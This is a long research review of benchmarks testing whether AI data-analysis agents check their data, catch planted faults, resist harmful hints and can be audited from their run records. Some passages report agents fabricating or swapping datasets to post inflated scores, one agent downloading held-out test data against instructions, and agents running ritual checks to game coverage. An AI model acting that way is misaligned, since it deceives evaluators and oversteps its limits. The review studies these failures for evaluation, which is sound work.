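For example, the researchers added ten days to the booking lead time of every hotel stay in 2016. No model detected the change, and the basic checks probably wouldn't help, because each value is plausible on its own. An agent would have to compare 2016 with other years.

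Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that landlocked countries such as Nepal had suspiciously high fish consumption. General knowledge is enough to spot this in a single row. The model then tried to correct the high values by multiplying them by 0.3, a number with no basis in the data.

The researchers also tried weak hints, which mostly gave the errors' locations, and strong hints, which described the errors. Hints generally improved the scores, but sometimes a weak hint led an agent to make a harmful change to a column it would otherwise have left alone. Any required check that includes a mandatory repair carries the same risk.

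Getting an immediate score may also have discouraged investigation. About 85% of o3-mini's tool calls went towards preparing another submission, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's. Data scientists also found the task difficult. In an hour, they improved the score by 6.2% on the easiest dataset and not at all on the hotel data.

### How much results vary between runs

An agent may find a problem in one run and miss it in the next. Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, measured this on simulated supply-chain records. The agent had to work out which suppliers had delivered poor-quality goods. No column recorded quality, so it could infer the answer only from later changes in orders and sales. This was a business problem rather than a fault in the data, but finding it required similar investigation.

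The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, with five runs in each of four conditions. They scored each run by dividing the number of supplier-product pairs the agent named correctly by the number of distinct pairs in its list and the correct list combined. A perfect answer scores 1, and the average over all 300 runs was 0.356.

Making the prompt unambiguous didn't raise the average, which was 0.394 with the clearer prompt and 0.409 with the original. Reasoning effort mattered far more for some models. GPT-5.4's average rose from 0.373 on its low setting to 0.875 on its highest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.460 on low to 0.343 on high.

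To measure consistency, the researchers divided the standard deviation of each set of five scores by its mean. The result averaged 0.12 for GPT-5.4 on its highest setting and 2.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its lowest. Five runs give a value of 2.0 when one scores above zero and the other four score zero. Someone who tested that agent once would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task at all, but one tester in five would see it partly succeed.

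They then combined quality and consistency in a single figure:

business utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × variation^0.88)

An agent whose standard deviation is half its mean keeps only about 29% of its score under this formula. The researchers took the two constants from a psychological theory of how people weigh losses, so the size of the penalty is a judgement, not a measurement. The underlying variation is more useful here than the penalty, because with one run per condition, as in the table of DiscRun-Bench's hinted and bare versions, luck could easily hide a hint's effect or produce an apparent one.

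### Whether automatic checks would be enough

If a company can automatically run the same checks on every dataset, it may not matter whether its agents check the data without being told to. A program that counts missing values does so on every run, and it works equally well when the scaffold doesn't let agents explore the data.

*SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) tested a gate of this kind. An agent received a record of a product's price, which was sometimes faulty, and decided how much stock to order. Before the order went through, the gate applied fixed rules to the record and its metadata, such as date and source. It replaced bad values with trusted ones when it could.

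The gate caught every case of five types of fault: out-of-date prices, changed column structures, missing required fields, superseded records and contradictions between sources. It blocked no valid orders. But it missed all the duplicate supplier records with conflicting terms, silent changes of unit and plausible outliers.

The gate recovered all of the measured loss from out-of-date prices, but its overall recovery was about zero (−4%) because most of the recoverable loss came from changes of unit, for which Besanson had written no rule. Excluding that fault raises the recovery to 62%.

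None of the four Claude models tested, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, flagged a data-quality problem by itself. This is weak evidence about their habits, because they never saw the dates or other metadata that would have revealed an old price. But it is a good argument for a gate, since even a careful agent couldn't have identified an old price without that metadata.

Finding other faults requires understanding what the data mean. A rule against negative numbers would delete some valid UK Biobank answers, and a script would compare fish consumption with geography only if someone had thought to include that check. Huang and colleagues argue that rule-based scripts often miss subtle problems. They labelled only 15 of the 221 cases in their collection as missing values, but 44 as contradictions between files. Difficult faults are probably less common than this sample suggests, because people would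 have fixed many of the simple ones without reporting them.

Fixed checks can also come from an agent's own judgement. The agents in *ArrivalBench* wrote automatic rules once they knew that records might arrive twice. An agent that recognised the fish figures as odd could likewise write a rule that flags high values for any landlocked country, but only after somebody or something had noticed the first odd value.

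## Whether exploring the data first improves the analysis

An agent that explores its data before starting work has a chance to notice an odd value, but exploring takes time and the agent may not use what it finds. Yuan and colleagues, whose benchmark grades written descriptions of datasets, also tested whether such descriptions lead to better answers. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same questions about Excel workbooks under three conditions:

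1. The model had only the workbook files.
2. It also had a description of the data that it had written itself.
3. It had the files and a correct description from the researchers, with no answers or solution hints in it.

The researchers took 12 tasks from DSBench, an existing collection based on data-analysis competitions, and added one real workbook from a vitamin D study.

### What a description contains and how it is scored

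Each description is a file with fixed fields. It lists the logical tables in the workbook, which often differ from the sheets because one sheet can hold several tables. For each table, it gives the location, number of rows, columns with their types and meanings, and links to other tables. It also includes a short written summary and basic column statistics, such as the share of filled cells, numeric summaries and outliers.

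In a workbook about vehicle depots, one block of cells mixes scenarios, hubs and depots. The correct description splits the block into three tables and lists five relationships between the workbook's tables. Claude put the whole block into one table and listed one relationship.

To score a description, a program pairs its tables and columns with those in the correct version, allowing for different names. It then calculates an F1 score for tables, columns and relationships:

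F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's items that match the correct description, and recall is the share of the correct items that the model found. If Claude's one relationship was right, its precision was 1, its recall was 0.2 and its F1 was 0.33. The program combines these scores with others in a weighted average:

| Part of the description | Weight | Share of the total |
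|---|---|---|
| Tables, columns and relationships | 3.0 | 38% |
| Data types and roles of columns | 2.0 | 25% |
| Names of tables and columns | 1.0 | 13% |
| Location in the workbook | 1.0 | 13% |
| Column statistics and outliers | 0.5 | 6% |
| Row counts | 0.4 | 5% |

Finally, an LLM judge rates the written summary, and a poor one can lower the total by up to 30%.

The column statistics, the part closest to a data audit, make up only 6% of the score. A model could report -999 as the minimum age in the patient table and earn those marks without explaining that -999 means "unknown". The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether a model understands how a workbook is organised.

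### How the descriptions changed the answers

On the vitamin D workbook, the models were more accurate when they wrote a description, and more accurate still when they were given the correct one. The gain was clearest on the practical task of turning repeated skin measurements into a clean table for each participant in summer and winter. On the DSBench tasks, descriptions helped most with the medium and difficult workbooks, and the correct description usually gave the best results.

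The paper discusses three cases in detail:

| Task | Model | Files only | Own description | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot allocation | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| Depot allocation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6/9 | 9/9 | 7/9 |
| Financial model | GPT-5.4 | 15/20 | 16/20 | 17/20 |

The financial workbook contained deliberate errors, including circular formulas, which depend on their own results, and the model was told to fix them. After writing its description, GPT-5.4 corrected its answers to two late questions about debt. Its total rose by only one, so it must have missed a question it had previously answered correctly. With the correct description, it also identified the row that caused a circular formula. This is direct evidence that a description can help a model locate a fault, but it concerns only one question, and the model had already been told that the workbook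 had errors.

Claude got one more question right with its own description because it worked through a full chain of vehicle transfers between depots. It got another two right with the correct description, but it had already calculated the right quantities for both and then picked the wrong multiple-choice letters. A list of tables seems unlikely to prevent that mistake, so luck may explain this part of the gain.

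Gemini fell from 9/9 to 7/9 because of a single mistake. It sent one depot's overflow vehicles to the wrong place, got the revenue wrong, and carried the error into the next question.

All these changes are based on a few questions, and the paper doesn't mention repeated runs. Łabędzki and colleagues found large differences between identical runs of the same agent, so changes this small could easily be due to chance. The broader pattern across tasks is better evidence than any of the three cases.

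### Why writing a description may help more than receiving one

Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing a description forced Gemini to inspect the tables and the transfer rule more closely. A model that receives a description can rely on it without going back to the workbook. This explanation is plausible, but there are others.

The improvement may come from extra computation, because a model that writes a description processes more text before it answers, and the researchers didn't hold the amount of text constant. Writing something first may also help regardless of its content, since the planning stage in DiscRun-Bench raised scores without reading the data. But extra writing can't explain why the correct description, which the model didn't have to write, usually gave the best results.

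To separate these effects, the researchers could give a model's description to a fresh copy of the same model, which would then have the same information without having done the inspection. If the copy did worse, the act of writing would matter. They could also have a model write an equally long text about something else before answering.

Agents can sometimes make up for a missing description by exploring the data themselves. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, a 2026 benchmark, normally gives agents descriptions of its databases and hints about data-quality problems that the researchers introduced. When three agents worked without either, their accuracy rose or fell by at most 5 percentage points, and they made 3 to 9 more tool calls per attempt. Removing only the hints changed the number of calls by about one. The missing descriptions, rather than the missing hints, therefore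 seem to have made the agents explore more.

Descriptions may matter more in Yuan and colleagues' study because spreadsheets are harder to explore. A database can list its tables on request, while a spreadsheet may not mark where one table ends and the next begins. The researchers also chose the 12 tasks for their complicated structure. The effect would probably be smaller on a single tidy table, such as the one with 1,000 patients, where the main problem is a bad value in an ordinary column.

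Some scaffolds make describing the data a fixed step. DS-STAR (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) writes and runs a script to summarise every data file before it plans the analysis. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it correctly answered 45% of the hard questions in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. The same model correctly answered 10% in ReAct, a simpler scaffold that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. DS-STAR also reviews and revises its plans, so not all of the gap can be attributed to the descriptions. The descriptions cover details such as column names and data types, and *Fail Loudly* still counted many normal-looking wrong answers from DS-STAR.

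### When models follow bad advice

Information supplied before modelling can also do harm. In *AssistedDS*, Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell good advice from bad on prediction tasks. They generated ten artificial datasets, so they knew which columns affected the outcome. They then withheld two useful columns from each dataset. A helpful hint was to add one of the withheld columns, and a harmful hint was to remove an important column the model already had.

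The model received a description of the data, a sample of the rows and one or more hints, and had to write a complete modelling script in a single response. The prompt told the model to decide whether to use the hints. In another condition, the prompt swapped the hints' labels, so it recommended the harmful hints and warned against the helpful ones. GPT-4.1 then judged which hints each script had used.

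| Model | Harmful hints used, no labels | Harmful hints used, labels swapped | Helpful hints used, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The first column covers runs with only harmful hints. When given only helpful hints, every model used all of them. The largest drop in predictive performance from following harmful hints was 32%, for GPT-4o-mini.

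The models had little chance to test the hints, since they couldn't run code or compare scores with and without a column. The prompt also introduced the hints as knowledge that might improve the solution. o4-mini still rejected 40% of the harmful ones, which shows some judgement.

A script can run without errors even when harmful hints have damaged the analysis. With only harmful hints, o4-mini produced a valid set of predictions in 95% of runs, compared with 84% with no hints. Luo and colleagues think this is because removing a column is simple and rarely causes an error.

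The researchers found similar behaviour with real Kaggle data when they edited public notebooks to include bad advice. In one, they added the claim that dropping the temperature from a bike-hire dataset cut the prediction error from 0.85 to 0.23. The models tended to follow such notebooks when the prompt recommended them.

### Why agents ignored a bad analysis but followed bad hints

These results seem to conflict with those of Au and colleagues, whose misleading exploratory analysis affected the choice of features in only 5% of cases in AIDE. But the two experiments differ in several ways:

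| | Harmful hints | Misleading analysis in AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An instruction to remove a named column | Findings, such as correlations, with no recommended action |
| Source | Outside advice in the user's prompt | A note from an earlier step |
| Standing instruction | Decide whether to use the advice | Avoid exploratory analysis |
| Chances to test it | None, since the model wrote one script | Many scripts, each with a validation score |
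| Models | o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |

The most important difference is probably the kind of information the model receives. A model can follow the instruction "remove this column" with one line of code. If it reads only that a column is strongly correlated with the target, it still has to decide what to do, and it may do nothing if its script already uses every column.

The scaffold probably matters too. AIDE's validation scores would tend to steer it away from a script that dropped an important column, while the models that received harmful hints had no such feedback. AIDE's ban on exploratory analysis may also have mattered.

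The difference in models is the hardest to assess because nobody has given GPT-5-mini the same hints. It is newer than the three models that received them, and among those three, the reasoning model o4-mini followed bad advice least often. GPT-5-mini might follow it even less often.

An evaluator could test these explanations with two versions of the information, one stating that the minimum age is -999 and the other telling the agent to treat -999 as missing. Running both versions with the same model, in AIDE and in a single-prompt set-up, would show whether the wording or the scaffold had the larger effect.

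If wording is the main cause, an exploration step would work better when it ended with specific actions. It would also be riskier, because a model that follows a correct instruction to blank out -999 values might just as readily follow a mistaken instruction to delete a valid column.

### Chemistry agents that didn't use their own results

Agents can also fail to use evidence they gathered themselves. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, which covers more than 25,000 runs across eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. The tasks included identifying ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra and training a model to predict a material's energy. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B in one of two simple scaffolds.

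The rates below come from a sample of 626 runs, all in the scaffold that logs explicit reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, evidence or a judgement. In a second pass, it drew links between steps, such as from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. The researchers then searched these diagrams for patterns:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
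| The agent gathered evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for a list of molecules with the right formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

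The 68% is the share of runs in which an agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence it ignored. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of using each result and gathered 20 per run, it would still leave at least one unused in about 64% of runs.

The labelling method may also inflate the figure. It counts every tool response as evidence, possibly including routine messages that a file has been saved. This may be why the rate was highest, at 82%, in procedural tasks such as running simulations, where the agents performed best. It was 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses.

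A result counts as unused when it has no link to a later step, and Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of. Claude also worked through each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed the link when the agent used a result much later. Experts who reviewed 25 runs agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels, but they appear to have checked the labels and links Claude had made, which is a weak test for missing links.

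The 26% is a share of all the labelled runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so the rate of revision after a contradiction could be higher. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* instead presents it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence.

The rates of unused evidence for individual models are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. An appendix table lists 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, but the accompanying text gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o.

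The researchers also started agents with steps replayed from an earlier run. In procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run improved results. In the spectra and ion tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Late steps from a failed run cut their success rate to 12% or less, so these agents did not ignore earlier work, whereas the agent in AIDE seems to have ignored it. Part of the drop may have occurred because replaying the steps in the ion task also used up some of a limited sample.

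Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix these problems, partly because the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the variation their statistical model explained. But the two scaffolds they tested differed mainly in how agents wrote their tool calls. Neither made an agent review its results before continuing, so the experiment can't show whether requiring this would help.

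## Whether auditing predicts caught faults better than checking the final answer

The claim that auditing predicts caught faults can mean two things. An evaluator with a batch of finished runs may want to know whether the checks in the run records or the final scores better identify the runs that caught the fault. Either measure only needs to correlate with catches. A developer may want to know whether an agent catches more faults by checking the data before modelling or by reviewing its own work at the end, which depends on how many catches each kind of check causes.

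No published study appears to have tested either meaning directly on data audits. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, outside reviewers of AI-written research, and tests that rerun an analysis on shuffled data.

### What a final score can reveal

A final score exposes some faults, hides others and rewards a few. These are the likely effects on the patient data, where the task is to predict who will return to hospital:

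| Fault | Effect on the score if the agent misses it |
|---|---|
| Ages of -999 in both the training and test files | Small for a decision tree, which can separate the code in both |
| Ages of -999 in the training file only | Lower, especially for a linear regression |
| 20 wrong labels among 1,000 test rows | Even a perfect model scores 98%, whether or not the agent noticed |
| Test rows that also appear in the training file | Higher |

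Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test rows also appear in the training data. The model gets all 200 right because it has memorised them, and it gets 80% of the other 800 right. That makes 840 correct predictions, so the reported score is 84%, although the model's accuracy on new patients is 80%. An agent that finds the shared rows and excludes them from the test reports 80%. Ranking by score would put this agent below one that missed the shared rows.

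An evaluator who scored the shared rows separately would notice the fault immediately, since a model with 80% accuracy would almost never get 200 out of 200 rows right by luck. But the evaluator would first have to search for shared rows, which is the check the agent skipped.

Fixing the two kinds of fault also changes the score in opposite directions. Agents that repair -999s in the training file tend to score higher, while agents that remove shared rows score lower. A high score therefore isn't a general sign that an agent caught the fault.

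A score is more informative if the evaluator knows the best result an honest analysis could get. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) set this limit themselves when they tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run research projects and write papers about them. They invented a task of classifying strings of coloured shapes and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the true rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

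The AI Scientist v2 reported over 97% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, but it hadn't trained on the test labels. The scores showed that something was wrong, but finding out what required inspecting the work behind them. Replacing the data also doesn't always produce a suspicious score. Agent Laboratory made up a dataset in one run and reported 66%, which is below the 70% ceiling.

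Scaffolds that use test scores to choose between attempts can make the problem worse. In another experiment, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah gave each system's selection step five candidate projects and reversed the order of their test scores, without changing the training and validation scores. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the project with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, compared with none when all the scores agreed. A selection step like this would probably choose the 84% analysis over the 80% one.

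### How differences between models can mislead

Counting checks has a problem of its own, because capable models may both check more often and catch more faults. Here is an invented comparison of two models, with 100 runs each on faulty data:

| Model | Caught, with an audit | Caught, without an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Weak | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
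| Both together | 60 of 120 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

Auditing makes no difference to how often either model catches the fault. In the combined figures, runs with an audit catch it twice as often as runs without one because most audited runs come from the strong model, which catches 60% of faults whether or not it audits.

Three statistics describe how well an audit predicts a catch:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of catches that came with an audit. There were 80 catches, 60 of them in audited runs, so it is 75%.
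- **Specificity** is the share of misses that came without an audit. There were 120 misses, 60 of them in runs without one, so it is 50%.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the two, 62.5%. A coin toss would get 50%.

Calculated separately, auditing has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10% for the strong model, and 30% and 70% for the weak one. Balanced accuracy is 50% for both. The combined figure is 12.5 points higher only because an audited run is more likely to come from the strong model. That might help an evaluator who doesn't know which model produced a run, but it gives a developer no reason to require audits.

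Differences between datasets can make audits appear to help catch faults even if they don't. This would happen if agents audited small tables more often and faults in small tables were easier to see.

Whether an agent runs a check also can't predict whether it catches a fault if every agent runs that check or none does. Au and colleagues' ordinary runs contained no exploratory analysis, according to their judge, so nobody could use them to compare how often agents catch faults with and without it.

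### Correct checks followed by wrong decisions

The published results in *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allow a similar calculation with real agents. The benchmark's 97 tasks use generated factory data and follow the rules of industrial quality control. At certain points the agent has to check whether the data justify the next analysis. For example, it should not analyse variation in a product if the gauge that measured it is too imprecise.

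The researchers made pairs of datasets that differ only in the result of such a check, so the right action is to continue with one and to stop or change course with the other. Across 13 models, agents acted correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. The agents were asked to declare the results of their checks, so their audits were prompted.

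In 272 of the 676 cases where the agent should not have continued, it reported a check result that the scoring program confirmed as correct. The agent made the right decision in only 71 of those 272 cases, or 26%. The published rates for each model imply that agents were right in 57 of the other 404 cases, or 14%. Twelve of the 13 models did better in the cases with a confirmed result, so stronger models doing more checks don't fully explain the difference.

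It still doesn't show that the checks caused the better decisions. An agent that stops has a reason to report the result that made it stop, and some cases may have been easier both to check and to decide. In some of the 404 cases, the agent also ran the check but reported it wrongly or not at all. Even if we ignore these problems, a confirmed check result would be a weak predictor, with a balanced accuracy of about 59%.

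The agents may look worse in these figures than in their reports, because the benchmark counts a decision as wrong if the agent ran a forbidden analysis, even if it then left the result out. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that 47% acted on invalid evidence at these points, with a range of 31% to 61%.

### A fair experiment

A sound test of whether auditing helps would compare runs of the same model, with the same scaffold, on matched data:

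1. Make a clean and a faulty copy of each dataset.
2. Assign each run at random to one of three groups. Agents in one group get only the task. Those in another must check the data before modelling. Those in the last must review their finished work, with the same limits on time and computation.
3. Count catches on the faulty copies and false alarms on the clean ones.
4. Compare the groups as assigned, including any runs in which the agent ignored the instruction.

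Randomly assigning which runs must include checks removes the confounding in the hypothetical comparison, because neither the model nor the dataset affects the assignment. Researchers can preserve this benefit by comparing the groups as assigned. Excluding runs in which the agent didn't follow its assigned instructions might remove those where it struggled most.

Agents that aren't told to audit will sometimes do so anyway, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Suppose agents told to audit do so in 95% of runs and catch 50% of faults, while the others audit in 40% of runs and catch 28%. The instruction raised the audit rate by 55 percentage points and the catch rate by 22, which suggests that each extra audit raised the chance of a catch by 22/55, or 40 percentage points. This estimate holds only if the instruction worked entirely by causing audits, but it could also have led agents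 to question the data throughout the run. Required audits may also be less thorough than those agents choose to do, so the experiment would measure the value of requiring audits better than the value of unprompted ones.

The experiment would need about 290 runs on faulty data in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 20% to 30%. It would need more if researchers ran the agent repeatedly on the same few datasets.

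Researchers could also use the free group to answer the evaluator's question. For each of the group's runs on faulty data, they would record the coverage of the five checks and the final score, then see which of the two better separated catches from misses on datasets they hadn't used to set the cut-offs. They would have to do this separately for each model. Even if coverage predicted catches well, that would not establish that the checks caused them. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) similarly points out that a signal in the run record can predict behaviour without identifying the step that caused the outcome.

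### The closest test so far

The closest study to this part of the design is *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a score for a coding agent's work adds anything once an evaluator knows the visible result and the cost of the run. In 1,255 runs on 158 tasks, three small Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, had to write a test that exposes a known bug in a piece of software.

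The visible result was whether the test ran and failed on the buggy code, as it should. To meet the stricter hidden outcome, the test also had to pass once the bug was fixed, give the same result when repeated, and keep failing after an unrelated change to the code. Only 28.8% of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the buggy code met this standard, so a process score could still help predict which ones would.

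LLM judges read the run records without seeing either result and rated qualities such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug. The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.728 by itself. Its ratings raised the AUC by 0.152 when added to the visible result, and by 0.050 when added to the visible result and the cost. The second gain could be anywhere from 0.013 to 0.095. Four smaller judges, including one that reasoned before giving its ratings, produced no gain distinguishable from zero.

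Simple measures provided most of the same predictive power. The researchers recorded things like how many files the agent had read and whether it had ever run its own test. Once the prediction included eight such measures, adding the largest judge improved it by only 0.020, and the true gain may have been zero. This is encouraging for coverage, which is also a simple count, but none of the eight measures concerned whether a dataset was sound.

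The main analysis pools three agents of different abilities, and the prediction doesn't account for which agent produced each run. Some of the gain could therefore come from identifying the stronger agent, as in the invented comparison. However, Yan and colleagues report repeating the analysis across the three agents.

The study also shows why a judge should score the process without access to the result. Giving the largest judge the outcome of the visible check raised its AUC by 0.103 on the same runs. An evaluator who did this would wrongly attribute information from the final answer to the run record.

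### How well agents review their finished work

To answer the developer's question, we need a figure for checks at the end. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide one for command-line tasks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They studied ten agents in a scaffold called Terminus-2. For each run, LLM judges found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated and scored that solution to learn whether it was already correct when the agent began reviewing it.

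The agents checked their solution in 99.5% of the runs that reached this point. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they detected, so they repaired about 30% of all wrong solutions. They accepted 90.3% of the correct ones. The review's balanced accuracy in detecting wrong solutions is therefore about 76%.

Nearly every agent performed a review, so whether an agent did one couldn't have predicted success. The agent's conclusion was more informative, but mainly when it concluded that there was an error. Those conclusions were right 92.7% of the time, whereas only 51.5% of the solutions that passed a review were correct.

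A late review of a data analysis could do better or worse than this. Command-line tasks often have a natural test, since a broken script fails when the agent runs it, whereas ages of -999 cause no error. But the agent has more evidence by the end of an analysis. It may notice that age has almost no effect on returns to hospital, find that strange and go back to the column. An early check has the advantage that the agent hasn't yet built anything on the bad data and doesn't know which repair would give the more attractive result.

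Nobody seems to have run both kinds of check on the same faulty datasets. *When Tools Silently Lie* found that recovery rates closely followed checking rates across different kinds of corrupted tool output, which might look like evidence that checking during a run works. When a tool returned outdated descriptions of the data, agents checked in 67% of runs and recovered in 65%. When it attached a number to the wrong label, they checked in 21% and recovered in 21%.

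However, the study counts a correct answer as a recovery only if the agent made a check or remarked on the problem, so the two rates were bound to move together. When the tool swapped the meanings of two columns, agents checked in 46% of runs and recovered in 46%, but 96% of their final answers were correct. Agents evidently often got the right answer without a check, and those runs don't count as recoveries.

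### What run records add for an outside reviewer

Even if an agent audited nothing, its run records may help somebody else find its mistakes. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested this on four flaws, using 200 research projects for each flaw, half with the flaw and half without. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for the flaw, first with only the finished paper and then with the paper, the logs and the code.

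| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four flaws | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy, leaks between training and test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |

Half the projects were flawed, so accuracy here equals balanced accuracy. When the reviewer had only the paper, it did about as well as random guessing.

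Part of that result was inevitable because the papers were written before the leaks were added, so they contain no sign of them. Natural examples of leaks were rare or absent, so the researchers created them by editing the code to put test rows into the training data and changing the logs to match. Leaks in real projects might leave clues in the paper, such as an implausibly high score. The comparison also doesn't test the logs and the code separately, and the code alone may be enough to detect a leak.

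The 30% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem where flaws are less common. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, the reviewer would flag about 78 of them along with about 270 sound projects, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. The team's research system saves each query, result and code version in an organised record that separate "audit agents" can search. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and exaggerated the results in 25 of them. An auditor using GPT-5.6-Sol then looked for the false claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with only the report.

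The low F1 is less informative than it looks. Half of the 50 claims were false, so an auditor that flagged every claim would get an F1 of 0.67. The auditor without the record probably flagged very few claims, which may have been reasonable, since it had nothing to check them against.

How the record is organised also affects how well auditors do. The researchers ran the same test on the records of two other systems, and the auditors did worse. One altered claim gave the share of stars with data in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they read pointed to another file for the true number.

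In a small study, four human reviewers had an hour to find errors in a paper with an audit agent and the full record, while four others had only the paper and the code. Those with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 of the planted errors, compared with 0.25 for the others. Because the same group had both the audit agent and the full record, the study can't show which mattered. With four people in each group, the size of the gap is also uncertain.

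These experiments planted false statements in reports, so the record was an ideal reference for checking them. But a fault in the data may appear in the record too. If -999s in the age column pull the mean down to 3.24, the record and the report will both give that figure. An auditor that compares the two will find that they agree, and to catch the fault it would have to question whether 3.24 is a plausible mean age.

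In one real incident, an audit agent reviewing a run on predicting the effects of protein mutations found that the research agent had downloaded held-out test data, despite instructions not to. Queen and colleagues went back to a saved state from before the download, tightened the system's restrictions and continued. The final score would have been a poor way to find this, because access to test data tends to improve scores.

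### Testing conclusions on shuffled data

An evaluator can learn a lot from final answers alone by collecting many of them. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled every column of a dataset independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns. An agent that still finds a relationship is responding to something other than the data.

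OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets, such as whether referees give more red cards to football players with darker skin. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed the original data 100 times and the shuffled data 100 times. The runs included small changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as extra irrelevant columns or a prompt that suggests the answer.

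A "yes" is well supported if it passes two tests:

- The average answer on the original data is reliably above 50.
- The answers on the original and shuffled data overlap by less than 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the two sets look identical.

Five datasets passed both tests and five failed both. The remaining one, about class sizes in California schools, shows why the second test is useful. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly more positive than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgage lending. But its answers overlapped with their shuffled version by 0.28, compared with only 0.10 for the mortgage dataset.

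The paper's main result is that a "yes" was not well supported in 6 of the 11 datasets. In five of those, the agent's average answer was "no", so it didn't usually make the unsupported claim. Relying on one run is still risky, because at least one run on every dataset gave a "yes".

Asking an agent how sure it was didn't work nearly as well. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how often repeating it would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the true frequency at 0.34 on the original data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

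This is a strong alternative to scoring the process. Nobody has to label run records or judge which checks were worthwhile, and an agent can't pass just by printing summary statistics. The main drawback is that it takes 200 runs for each question, though for most of the datasets the verdict was stable after about five.

But it tests whether a conclusion reflects the data, and faulty data can consistently support a false conclusion. Suppose one hospital records unknown ages as -999 and has an unusually high rate of returning patients. The agent will find in run after run that "younger" patients return more often. Shuffling breaks the link between age and returns, so the answers on the shuffled data will be quite different, and the false conclusion will pass both tests. Rows shared between the training and test data could go undetected in a similar way.

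A better output test for planted faults would be to run the agent many times on the clean and faulty copies of a dataset and compare the answers. If the answers shift, the agent didn't fully deal with the fault. If they stay the same, either the agent repaired the fault or the fault didn't affect the result, and an evaluator would need the run record to tell which. The test doesn't work on a real dataset, because nobody has a clean copy of it.

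### When rewarded checks become a ritual

One objection to scoring audits is that agents will learn to perform them just for the score. An agent could begin every run with the same few lines of code that make all five checks, ignore the output, and still get full coverage. Training agents on coverage would probably produce this behaviour, and coverage would then stop predicting which agents catch faults, even if it had before.

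Agents already do some checking that has little effect. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, compared agents with and without an instruction to validate their work. With the instruction, they resubmitted their work unchanged in 18% of cases, compared with 3% without it. Resubmitting unchanged work is reasonable if the work was already good, but the instruction didn't improve the average score either. The score was 0.1 points lower with it, and the true effect was probably between -1.8 and 1.7 points. The paper attributes this to agents tending to test their work on cases like the examples they already had.

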